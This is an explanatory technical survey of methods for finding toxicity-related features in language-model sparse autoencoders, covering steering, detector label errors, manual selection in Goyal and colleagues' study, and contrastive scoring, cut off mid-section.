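# Automated methods for finding toxicity features in sparse autoencoders

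## What is a toxicity feature, and why is it hard to find?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activity in a form that people can inspect. It represents each internal state as a short list of active features from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Toxicity features are the few that respond to insults, slurs or threats, or push the model towards writing them. Researchers use them to detect toxic text and to make models produce less of it. The features come without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards which ones relate to toxicity. They have usually done this by running a few offensive phrases through the SAE and examining the features that respond.

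### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector for each token, usually several hundred to several thousand numbers long. These vectors are the model's activations. Most work on toxicity uses the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. Changing the residual stream at one layer can therefore affect everything the model computes after it.

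The individual numbers in an activation vector rarely mean one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction across many neurons, and the directions overlap. The overlap does limited harm because only a few concepts matter on any one token. Researchers train SAEs to try to recover these directions.

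### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ numbers, and let $M$ be the SAE width, which is much larger than $n$. The encoder turns $x$ into $M$ feature activations, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The number $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on that token, which is zero when the feature is inactive. The vector $d_i$, column $i$ of $W_{dec}$, is the feature's decoder vector, the direction that the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping the number of active features, or the total size of their activations, small.

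The function $\sigma$ helps keep most features at zero, and SAE builders use three main versions of it. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and training adds a penalty on the sum of the activations to push small positive values down. TopK sets all but the $K$ largest values on each token to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold $\theta_i$, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The choice affects what it means for a feature to "fire". For example, a TopK autoencoder can set a feature to zero because $K$ others were stronger on that token, even if the feature's own value was no lower than usual.

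The dictionaries are large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on one layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) released SAEs for every layer of seven open Qwen models. The 27-billion-parameter model has 64 layers with about 80,000 features each, or about five million in total, and 50 or 100 features per layer are active on a token.

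An SAE also reconstructs the model's activations incompletely. The three SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. If some information about toxicity is in the unexplained part, no choice of SAE features will recover it.

### Steering and ablation

Two interventions turn a feature from something researchers observe into something they can use. Steering adds a multiple of the decoder vector to the activation $h$ while the model runs:

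$$h' = h + \alpha\,d_i$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The effect depends heavily on the size of $\alpha$, and features differ in how strongly they activate. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, a study of detoxification with SAEs, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) therefore set $\alpha$ to between 0.5 and 2.5 times the largest activation the feature reached on the SAE's training data.

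Ablation replaces the feature's own activation with a constant $c$, which is either zero or the feature's average:

$$h' = h + (c - f_i(h))\,d_i$$

This form leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. With $c = 0$, ablation has no effect on tokens where the feature is inactive. Steering with a fixed $\alpha$ changes the activation at every token, toxic or not, unless the researchers add a condition.

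### Splitting and absorption

Features do not correspond one-to-one with human concepts. Wider SAEs often divide one concept among several narrower features, which is called feature splitting. For example, a small SAE may have a single feature for mathematics, while a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry.

Feature absorption occurs when a general feature fails to fire on cases it should cover because a more specific feature already includes its direction. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature for words beginning with S that did not fire on "short", where a feature for the word "short" fired instead.

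Absorption arises from the training objective, which favors fewer active features. Every "short" begins with S, so the SAE can represent the word with one active feature instead of two without losing accuracy. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. The same pressure would apply to a general feature for insults and a narrow one for a particular slur. The general feature could then fail to activate on the slur, and a person reading its top examples would have no reason to suspect this.

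### What counts as toxic

Researchers use "toxic" for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on people for their religion, race or sexuality. Some also include hostility without offensive words, such as insinuation. These do not always occur together. Swearing at a broken printer is profane but not hateful, and a claim that some group does not belong in the country is hateful even when politely worded. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, use "toxicity" for rude or unreasonable language in general and "hate speech" for language that targets people for protected characteristics. They found that published work often measures toxicity and then reports on hate speech. Goyal and colleagues focus on English profanity, vulgarity and derogatory remarks, and list the omission of hateful and extremist language as a limitation.

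The most common definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, which calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw published large collections of online comments that people rated on this basis. Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* reports that raters could choose "toxic" for comments somewhat likely to drive a reader away and "very toxic" for hateful or aggressive ones very likely to do so. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the rating instructions were looser than the public definition, because raters could label a comment toxic if it was rude or if they guessed that it would make readers leave.

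Human rating is too slow for scoring millions of model outputs, so most studies use automatic detectors. One is Jigsaw's Perspective API, an online service that returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for attributes such as threat, insult, profanity and identity attack. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day of service. The main open-source alternative is Detoxify, a set of models trained on Jigsaw data from three public competitions, according to the model card for one of them, Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*. Their labels include obscenity, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit content.

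To measure the toxicity of what a model writes, rather than what it reads, researchers mostly use RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built it by scoring sentences from English web pages with Perspective and drawing 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They cut each of these 100,000 sentences in half and used the first half as a prompt. A model continues the prompt, and a detector scores the continuation. They count a prompt as toxic if it scores at least 0.5, and about 22,000 do. GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, still produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for about 48% of the non-toxic prompts.

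### How label errors reach the features

Detectors agree with people fairly well on average. Gehman and colleagues found that Perspective matched their own judgements on 88 of 100 web documents and 80 of 100 texts by GPT-2. But the mistakes follow patterns. Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence that Perspective over-flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs and harmless sentences that name an identity, such as "I am a gay man", and that it misses implicit hate. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. According to Detoxify's documentation, which they quote, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

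An automated search carries these mistakes into its choice of features. Most methods compare a toxic set of texts with a clean set and favour features that are active on the toxic set and quiet on the clean one. If a detector has sorted the texts, friendly swearing ends up in the toxic set and veiled hostility in the clean set. Following these labels, the search ranks a feature for swear words above one for veiled hostility. If the researchers then measure detoxification with the same detector, they repeat the mistake by counting a drop in friendly swearing as a drop in toxicity. Human labels reduce the problem but don't remove it, because raters disagree and the rating instructions contain their own definition of toxicity.

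Switching detectors offers only limited protection against a detector's errors. Goyal and colleagues compared Detoxify with Perspective on the outputs of one of their experiments and found a correlation of 0.91, which shows that their result does not depend on one piece of software. The correlation is weaker evidence that either detector is right, because both are based on Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

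Labels also change over time. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) found that rescoring the models in HELM, a widely used benchmark, with a newer version changed their ranking. Rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in the same way cut the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49%, as Hartmann and colleagues recount. Toxic sets with the same name can thus contain quite different texts if they come from different years.

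### The selection problem

A method for finding toxicity features takes a language model, its SAEs, a toxic set, a clean set and a small number $k$. It returns a set $S$ of at most $k$ features from the full collection, which may contain tens of thousands to millions. The criteria for a good $S$ depend on its purpose.

For detection, $S$ should separate toxic from clean texts that were not used in the search. A simple rule is to flag a text as toxic if any feature in $S$ fires on any of its tokens. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that the rule flags).

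If the goal is to change what the model writes, steering or ablating the features in $S$ should reduce the toxicity of its continuations as much as possible while keeping the text fluent and preserving the model's other abilities. The problem would be trivial without these constraints, since gibberish is rarely toxic.

Testing every feature is impractical for this second purpose. Goyal and colleagues measured toxicity on 1,199 difficult prompts. Running that test on each of the roughly 16,000 features in one of the narrower Gemma Scope SAEs, one at a time and at a single strength, would take almost 20 million continuations. Covering all 26 layers of the model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, would take about 500 million, not counting combinations of features. Methods therefore start with a score that takes little compute to pick candidates, and run the more demanding tests only on those.

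Toxicity features are also inactive most of the time. Goyal and colleagues found that two of the most effective features in their study had non-zero activations in fewer than 0.5% of cases on general text. Ordinary text will therefore seldom reveal such features, and a handful of offensive phrases can reveal only the features those phrases activate.

### Why detection and control can need different features

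An SAE's encoder determines which tokens activate a feature, while the feature's decoder vector determines what it adds to the residual stream, and so how it affects later layers and the next word. Bricken and colleagues therefore interpret both what activates a feature and its downstream effects, and Templeton and colleagues test the two separately.

If a news report quotes a slur shouted at a football match, a feature that fires on the slur is useful for detection. But its decoder vector might mainly raise the probability of words that tend to follow in such reports, like "apology" or "ban". Subtracting the vector would then do little to make a model more civil.

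A feature can also contribute to toxic output when the text so far is innocuous. Gehman and colleagues found that some innocuous prompts led every model they tested to write highly toxic text. These prompts ended in an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". A comparison of toxic and clean texts could easily miss the features involved, because they are active before anything toxic appears.

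Methods for explaining features divide the same way. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes input-based methods, which collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly, from output-based methods, which list the words that its decoder vector promotes. The survey reports that researchers have found output-based methods more promising for controlling what a model writes. Most people still look first at the texts that activate a feature.

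### What "scalable" and "robust" mean

Goyal and colleagues chose their features partly by hand. They say this is labour-intensive and may miss toxicity that depends on context, and they call for methods that are "scalable and robust". Both words need a definition before they can be used to judge a method.

A method is scalable if the human hours and computing it requires stay manageable as the number of features, layers and models grows. Human reading soon becomes impractical. The main Gemma Scope release of Lieberum and colleagues contains more than 30 million features, which would take over 500,000 hours to read at one minute each. The amount of computing depends on the kind of test. One pass of a labelled text through the model gives the activations of every feature in a layer, so scoring 80,000 features on that text takes little more computing than scoring ten. Steering requires a new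 set of continuations for each feature, and a written description from a language model requires at least one request per feature. Training the SAEs takes far more computing than any of these tests, but the publishers of the open suites have already done it.

A method is robust if the features it chooses still work when conditions change. They should work on text from sources other than the search data, on changed wording such as a paraphrased threat or a misspelt slur, and in other languages if the method is meant to cover them. Gaps can be easy to miss. Chanin and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.81 for the S-word feature, but only a test that included "short" would have exposed its failure on that word.

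The method should also give comparable results on another SAE of the same model with a different width, sparsity or random seed. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs that could be used for this test. Its SAEs for the Gemma 3 models range from about 16,000 to a million features, and for selected layers they include repeated training runs that differ only in the random seed. The same index refers to different features in different SAEs, so researchers have to compare what the selected features detect, or how the model's output changes when they intervene on those features.

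## How were toxicity features picked by hand?

Goyal and colleagues present *Breaking Bad Tokens* as the first systematic study of detoxifying language models with SAEs. They found their features using a list of offensive words, two simple rankings and manual inspection. According to *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025), Templeton and colleagues had already taken a similar approach, writing prompts about a chosen topic and inspecting the features that responded most strongly.

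### From a word list to a few features

The search begins with one sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms. Goyal and colleagues ran it through the model and the SAE. If $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the model's activations on the $T$ tokens of the sequence, each feature $i$ gets two scores:

$$p_i = \max_t f_i(x_t) \qquad\qquad n_i = \#\{t : f_i(x_t) > 0\}$$

They took the top five features by peak activation and the top ten by the number of tokens on which each fired, and kept the two lists separate to compare them.

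The two scores favour different features. A feature that responds very strongly to a single slur and to nothing else can lead the peak ranking with a token count of one, while a feature that responds weakly to most of the list will lead the token-count ranking. Neither score uses clean text, so a feature that fires on nearly every token of any document would also get a high token count, and only a later check can remove it.

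Goyal and colleagues made that check by hand. They read the candidates' descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature of many open SAEs, and discarded irrelevant candidates. They kept, for example, feature 10177 at layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Its page has two labels written by language models, "explicitly censored profanity" and "explicit language and strong profanity". The tokens its decoder vector promotes most are largely endings of swear words, such as "cking" and "tty". The feature is active on 0.047% of tokens.

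Everything on this page supports the same interpretation, but that isn't true for every feature. For a feature at layer 2 of the same model, Neuronpedia gives one label about using profanity and another about variations of the word "swear". If the second is right, the feature may also fire on text about witnesses swearing an oath. Automated descriptions are also often wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined 50 for a Gemma-2-2B SAE and judged 19 inadequate. Researchers who rely on the labels can therefore discard useful features or keep ones that don't help.

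After the check, each ranking left between three and eight features per layer.

Goyal and colleagues' 2025 workshop poster on the same study describes a different first step. It ranks features by the mean absolute difference in activation between toxic sentences and their polite rewrites, which are paired in the ParaDetox dataset. The Neuronpedia check follows as before. The results below come from the word list.

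### Models, prompts and baselines

Goyal and colleagues studied two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They wanted one layer near the middle of each model and one near the end, so they used layers 5 and 10 of the 12 in GPT-2 Small and layers 10 and 20 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B.

Each model continued the 1,199 difficult RealToxicityPrompts prompts by up to 20 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. Detoxify scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1, and the main measure is the average score. To check fluency, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded 250 continuations as incoherent, somewhat incoherent or coherent. Seven standard benchmarks tested whether the models could still answer questions and draw inferences.

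Apart from ablation, which set a feature to zero, Goyal and colleagues tried three kinds of steering:

- Constant steering subtracts a feature's decoder vector at every token.
- Conditional per-input steering subtracts it throughout a text, but only if the feature exceeds a small threshold on at least one token.
- Conditional per-token steering subtracts it only at the tokens where the feature exceeds the threshold.

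They compared these with five existing methods. The simplest was prompting the model to produce only non-toxic content. Supervised fine-tuning retrains the model on example texts, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) retrains it on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. ProFS edits the model's weights to remove directions linked to toxicity, and LM-Steer learns an adjustment to the model's word embeddings.

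Subtracting several features at once can damage the text, so for constant steering Goyal and colleagues tried the remaining features one at a time and reported the best. This added another round of selection, based on measured effect rather than labels. Testing three to eight features at five strengths takes roughly 18,000 to 48,000 continuations per layer for each ranking. They don't describe using a separate set of prompts to choose the best feature, so the reported figures probably overstate the method's performance slightly.

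### What ablation and steering achieved

Ablation lowered average toxicity moderately, by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. DPO did better than ablation on both models, as did LM-Steer on Gemma. Ablation can only remove what a feature is contributing at that moment, whereas steering can push the model further in the opposite direction.

Constant steering reduced toxicity much more. In GPT-2, subtracting a single feature at layer 5 brought toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2.0 and 2.5 times the feature's maximum activation. However, nearly all of GPT-2's continuations were incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above, so the near-zero scores came from unusable text. Conditional steering largely preserved GPT-2's fluency but removed less toxicity. The per-token version reduced toxicity by 0.05 to 0.12 less than the per-input version.

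The Gemma results are better evidence that the method works. Steering with one feature at either layer reduced toxicity to about 0.11 at strength 2.5 and beat all five existing methods at strengths of 1.5 and above. Fluency stayed close to the unsteered model's, except under per-input steering at layer 20 at the highest strength. Conditional steering was nearly as effective as constant steering. Goyal and colleagues suggest that Gemma may tolerate steering better because it is larger or because its SAEs use JumpReLU while GPT-2's use ReLU, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

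Benchmark scores barely changed, even under constant steering at full strength. The largest drops were about 6% for GPT-2 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and about 2% for Gemma on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Goyal and colleagues think GPT-2 could write gibberish and still mostly keep its scores because steering makes it hard for the model to find replacement words but leaves its knowledge intact. The benchmarks also only require choosing among given answers, so they would not detect a loss of writing ability.

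Steering with SAE features does not always keep scores stable. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) strengthened features that make a model refuse harmful requests, and performance fell on several benchmarks, even for harmless inputs.

In a smaller test, Goyal and colleagues checked whether a detoxified model could still understand toxic language. They asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B about the history of a swear word and why racial slurs cause harm. Under per-token steering, its answers were much the same as before, except that some of the offensive words were garbled or censored. They judged the answers by reading them and did not compute a score.

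### How much the ranking mattered

Goyal and colleagues report that features chosen by token count worked better than those chosen by peak activation. For constant steering, the advantage varies widely between layers.

| Model and layer | Best feature by token count | Best feature by peak activation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 5 | 22454: toxicity near zero | 21237: a large reduction, but not to near zero |
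| GPT-2 Small, layer 10 | 10177 | 10177 (the same feature) |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 14326: toxicity about 0.11 | 11992: toxicity 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 7579: toxicity about 0.11 | 13324: toxicity 0.12 |

*Toxicity under constant steering at strength 2.5.*

The rankings led to the same feature at one layer and to almost equally good ones at another. At layer 10 of Gemma, however, success depended on the ranking. The feature ranked highest by peak activation had no benefit at strengths up to 1.0 and did worse than DPO and LM-Steer even at 2.5, while another feature in the same SAE beat every existing method. A team using only the peak ranking would have concluded that SAE steering does not work well at this layer.

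A likely reason is that ranking by token count favours features that respond to many different offensive words, whereas a single word can produce a high peak. *Tokenized SAEs* gives some support for this, reporting that many features in the GPT-2 SAEs that Goyal and colleagues used mostly reflect simple statistics of the input. Peak values are also hard to compare because some features have higher activations than others regardless of what they represent. Another possible explanation is that the token-count list had ten places and the peak list had five, so the first had more chances to include a good feature. The study shows that the choice of ranking can matter a great deal, but it covered only one word list and four layers, so it doesn't establish that counting tokens is better in general.

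### What the procedure misses

Some threats contain no swear words. "I know where your children go to school" is a threat in some conversations and small talk in others, so a feature that detects the threat depends on the surrounding conversation, which a list of swear words does not provide. For the same reason, such a list would miss features that respond to sarcasm or to politely worded hostile claims about a group.

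The list was also in English, so it would not reveal a feature specific to insults in Hindi or Spanish. Even in English, it covers only the profanity its writer thought of. It can omit regional insults, new slang and deliberate misspellings without anyone noticing, because the procedure does not estimate how many relevant features it missed.

Goyal and colleagues examined only two of the 12 layers in GPT-2 and two of the 26 in Gemma. They acknowledge that other layers might give different results. Neuronpedia lists a feature for negative language and profanity at layer 21 of Gemma, one layer after the later of the two they examined. Their experiments don't show whether it would have worked better or worse than the feature at layer 20.

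They used two small models, partly because open SAEs existed for them, so it is unclear whether the results carry over to larger chat models. For future evaluations, they recommend multilingual data and human annotation, since automatic detectors may miss harms specific to a culture. They regard the selection pipeline as a proof of concept, so they call for scalable and robust methods. For the procedure as they ran it, the lack of robustness is a more serious problem than the lack of scalability.

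### How long would it take to read everything?

Checking the candidates from a word list takes little time. The two rankings yield at most 15 features per layer, or 390 across all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. At one minute each, a person could read them in six and a half hours. The work becomes impractical only when researchers want to be sure they have missed nothing, because they then have to read every feature.

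EleutherAI, a research group that builds tools for labelling features automatically, says there are far too many features for people to label by hand. In one of its comparisons, language models explained 350 features and one person explained 35. It doesn't report the time per feature, so the estimates below assume three speeds: ten seconds to glance at an existing label, one minute to read the label and a few example texts, and five minutes to also try out some new sentences. The feature counts are the SAE widths listed on Neuronpedia, multiplied by the number of layers in rows that cover a whole model.

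| What a person reads | Features | 10 seconds each | 1 minute each | 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, one layer, narrow SAE | 16,384 | 46 hours | 273 hours | 1,365 hours |
| GPT-2 Small, one layer | 24,576 | 68 hours | 410 hours | 2,048 hours |
| Gemma-2-2B, one layer, wider SAE | 65,536 | 182 hours | 1,092 hours | 5,461 hours |
| GPT-2 Small, all 12 layers | 294,912 | 819 hours | 4,915 hours | 24,576 hours |
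| Gemma-2-2B, all 26 layers, narrow SAEs | 425,984 | 1,183 hours | 7,100 hours | 35,499 hours |
| Gemma-2-2B, all 26 layers, wider SAEs | 1,703,936 | 4,733 hours | 28,399 hours | 141,995 hours |

A person who spent one minute per feature and worked 1,800 hours a year would need about seven weeks to review the narrow SAE for one layer of Gemma, and about four years to review the narrow SAEs for all its layers. The wider SAEs would take almost 16 years, and Goyal and colleagues found that steering with single features worked less well in them. Adding a second reader to measure how often people disagree would double these times. Glancing at labels instead would save most of the time, but the selection would then depend on how accurate the labels are.

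Newer SAEs make reading every feature even less practical. In the model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the developers generally recommend widths of about 64,000 or 256,000 features. At a minute per feature, reading one SAE of the larger size would take about 4,400 hours, or nearly two and a half years of full-time work for a single layer.

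## How well does comparing toxic and clean text work?

Goyal and colleagues ranked features by their response to offensive words alone, then discarded the irrelevant ones by hand. Contrastive scoring automates much of that filtering. Researchers run toxic and clean texts through the model and its SAE, score each feature by how differently it behaves on the two sets, and keep the features with the largest differences. A feature that fires on nearly every text scores close to zero because it is as common in clean text as in toxic text.

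Comparing toxic and clean text works well for detection. In English, a handful of features chosen this way can identify toxic texts with an F1 above 0.90. A high score is weaker evidence of what a feature represents, and the score depends heavily on which clean texts the researchers used.

### One value per text

A feature has an activation on every token, but a toxicity label usually applies to a whole text. Researchers therefore pool the activations into one value per text. For a text $s$ with $T$ tokens, maximum pooling keeps the highest activation and mean pooling takes the average:

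$$a_i^{\max}(s) = \max_t f_i(x_t) \qquad\qquad a_i^{\text{mean}}(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(x_t)$$

Some methods simplify maximum pooling further and record only whether the feature fired on any token.

Maximum pooling suits toxicity because a single slur can make a long comment toxic. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* to look for reasoning-related features. They chose it because it keeps the strongest response, gives no extra weight to repeated cues and is less sensitive to text length.

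Length still matters because a long text gives a feature more chances to fire. Suppose a feature fires at random on 0.05% of tokens, about the rate of the GPT-2 profanity feature that Goyal and colleagues kept. It would fire at least once in about 1% of 20-token texts, 10% of 200-token texts and 39% of 1,000-token texts. If the toxic texts had 1,000 tokens each and the clean ones 200, the feature would seem to be 30 percentage points more common in toxic text, even though it was unrelated to toxicity. Real features tend to fire in clusters, so the effect is usually smaller, but it is safest to compare texts of similar length.

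Mean pooling has the opposite weakness. An activation of 10 on a single slur gives an average of 0.5 in a 20-token comment and 0.01 in a 1,000-token one. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the same trade-off for methods that don't use SAEs: averaging dilutes signals found on only a few tokens, while taking the maximum is more sensitive to outliers. In its tests, maximum pooling worked best for social and governance topics. For environmental text, it was better to use only the last token, whose activation can draw on everything before it. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) instead keeps the largest few activations on each token and sums them over the text, which gives longer texts higher values.

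The pooling method also affects what kind of features a search finds. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compares max-pooled features from ordinary SAEs with features from SAEs trained on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. Given descriptions of the max-pooled features, a language model could identify the right text among ten options 95% of the time, because the descriptions referred to specific words. But when asked which list of features described a text more completely, the model chose the averaged features about 80% of the time. This suggests that max pooling will find slurs more easily than a hostile tone that runs through a whole text.

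*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also averaged activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding them. In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% represented a stable concept that a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could not explain, compared with 17.2% for a standard SAE. This approach requires training new SAEs, so researchers using existing open suites have to pool after encoding.

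### The scores

The simplest score is the difference in firing frequency. Let $p_i^{\text{tox}}$ and $p_i^{\text{clean}}$ be the shares of toxic and clean texts on which feature $i$ fires:

$$\Delta p_i = p_i^{\text{tox}} - p_i^{\text{clean}}$$

This score doesn't account for how strongly a feature fires. It also favours common features, because a feature that fires on 3% of toxic texts cannot score above 0.03, however reliable it is.

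The difference in mean activation takes strength into account. With $\bar a_i$ as the average pooled activation over a set of texts, it is

$$\Delta a_i = \bar a_i^{\text{tox}} - \bar a_i^{\text{clean}}$$

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) used a score of this kind to choose features for reducing toxicity. Because features have different scales, the score can rank a feature whose activations reach 100 above one whose activations reach 5, even if the second separates toxic from clean text much better.

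Cohen's d corrects for scale by dividing the difference by the feature's typical spread:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{\text{tox}} - \bar a_i^{\text{clean}}}{s_i} \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{tox}}-1)(s_i^{\text{tox}})^2 + (n_{\text{clean}}-1)(s_i^{\text{clean}})^2}{n_{\text{tox}}+n_{\text{clean}}-2}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts in a set, and $s_i^{\text{tox}}$ and $s_i^{\text{clean}}$ are the standard deviations within the toxic and clean sets. By convention, a Cohen's d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Ma and colleagues ranked features by Cohen's d and took the top 100 as candidates.

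The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text has a higher pooled activation than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC}_i = P\big(a_i(s_{\text{tox}}) > a_i(s_{\text{clean}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(a_i(s_{\text{tox}}) = a_i(s_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The AUC depends only on the order of the values, so their scale and any extreme values don't affect it. But a rare feature is zero on both texts in most pairs, which keeps its AUC close to 0.5. If researchers record only whether a feature fires, the AUC equals $0.5 + \Delta p_i/2$, so it ranks features in the same order as the frequency difference $\Delta p_i$.

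Mutual information measures how much a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. For activation $Z_i$ and label $Y$, it is

$$I(Z_i;Y) = \sum_{z}\sum_{y} P(z,y)\,\log\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}$$

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used mutual information to choose features in SpARE, a method for controlling whether a model answers from memory or from a supplied passage. Mutual information can find patterns that a difference in averages would miss, such as a feature with moderate activations on toxic text and either zero or very high ones on clean text. However, it doesn't show which kind of text a feature is associated with, so a feature that fires only on clean text can score as highly as one that fires only on toxic text. SpARE therefore uses the difference in means to determine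 this. It adds features from the top of the ranking until they account for a chosen share of the total mutual information. Zhao and colleagues' results improved as they used more examples to estimate mutual information, up to 128, and changed little after that.

Steering Target Atoms (STA) combines two of these scores. It keeps a feature only if the difference in means and the difference in frequency both reach a threshold:

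$$\Delta a_i \ge \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta p_i \ge \beta$$

The frequency condition removes features whose average depends on a few extreme texts, and the mean condition removes features that fire more often on one set but only weakly. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared safe answers with unsafe ones and strengthened the features that were more active on the safe ones. Its main experiments set both thresholds at the top 35%, a loose filter that can leave thousands of features. On RealToxicityPrompts, the paper's method, STA, raised the success rate of detoxification in Gemma-2-9B from 58% to 77%. Steering with the average difference in the model's raw activations, without an SAE, reached 74%, so most of the gain did not depend on selecting features.

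No score is best for every purpose. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) used four of the scores to choose features for steering, and none came first on every task. Ma and colleagues, however, got consistent results when they replaced Cohen's d with AUC or the ratio of firing frequencies.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and records only whether each of three features fires on each text.

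| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts on which it fires | 1,200 | 1,700 | 60 |
| Clean texts on which it fires | 40 | 900 | 0 |
| Frequency difference | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Precision | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| F1 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Cohen's d | 1.61 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

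For feature A, the frequency difference is 1,200/2,000 − 40/2,000 = 0.58. Its precision is 1,200/1,240, or about 0.97, because 1,200 of the 1,240 texts it fires on are toxic. Its recall is 1,200/2,000, or 0.60. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which gives 0.74.

All the scores rank C last, although it never fires on a clean text. C might be a feature for one slur that A misses because of feature absorption. If A misses all 60 toxic texts that C fires on, flagging a text when either feature fires catches 1,260 toxic texts and still flags only 40 clean ones. Recall rises from 0.60 to 0.63, precision stays at 0.97 and F1 rises from 0.74 to 0.76. A few dozen features like C could add much more, but a ranking that scores each feature separately places them below B and every other common, imprecise feature.

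A researcher who took the top two features would choose A and B. If the two fire independently within each set, together they catch 94% of the toxic texts and flag 46% of the clean ones. Their F1 is 0.78, which is higher than for A and C, but that advantage depends on the two sets being the same size. On a website where 5% of comments are toxic, only about 10% of the comments flagged by A and B would be toxic, compared with 62% for A and C. A detector can therefore score well on balanced data and still flag too many clean texts to be useful in practice.

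Researchers can avoid features like B by discarding those that fire too often on clean text before ranking the others. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, did this to find features related to hazardous biology. They discarded every feature that was active on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, more often than a threshold, such as 1%. They then ranked the remaining features by how often they were active on a collection of biology texts and took the top 10, 20 or 50.

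With a limit of 1% of clean texts, this rule would remove both A and B from the example and put C first. With a limit of 3%, it would remove only B. Farrell and colleagues' rule is good at avoiding false alarms, but a strict limit can remove the most useful feature. The limit also has to match the unit of counting, since a feature active on 2% of texts may be active on far less than 1% of tokens.

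### A toxicity detector with no training

*Qwen-Scope* uses the frequency difference to find toxicity features. The Qwen Team tested it on the language models Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, whose SAEs have about 32,000 and 64,000 features per layer, respectively. For English, they found features using 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts, then tested them on another 500 of each.

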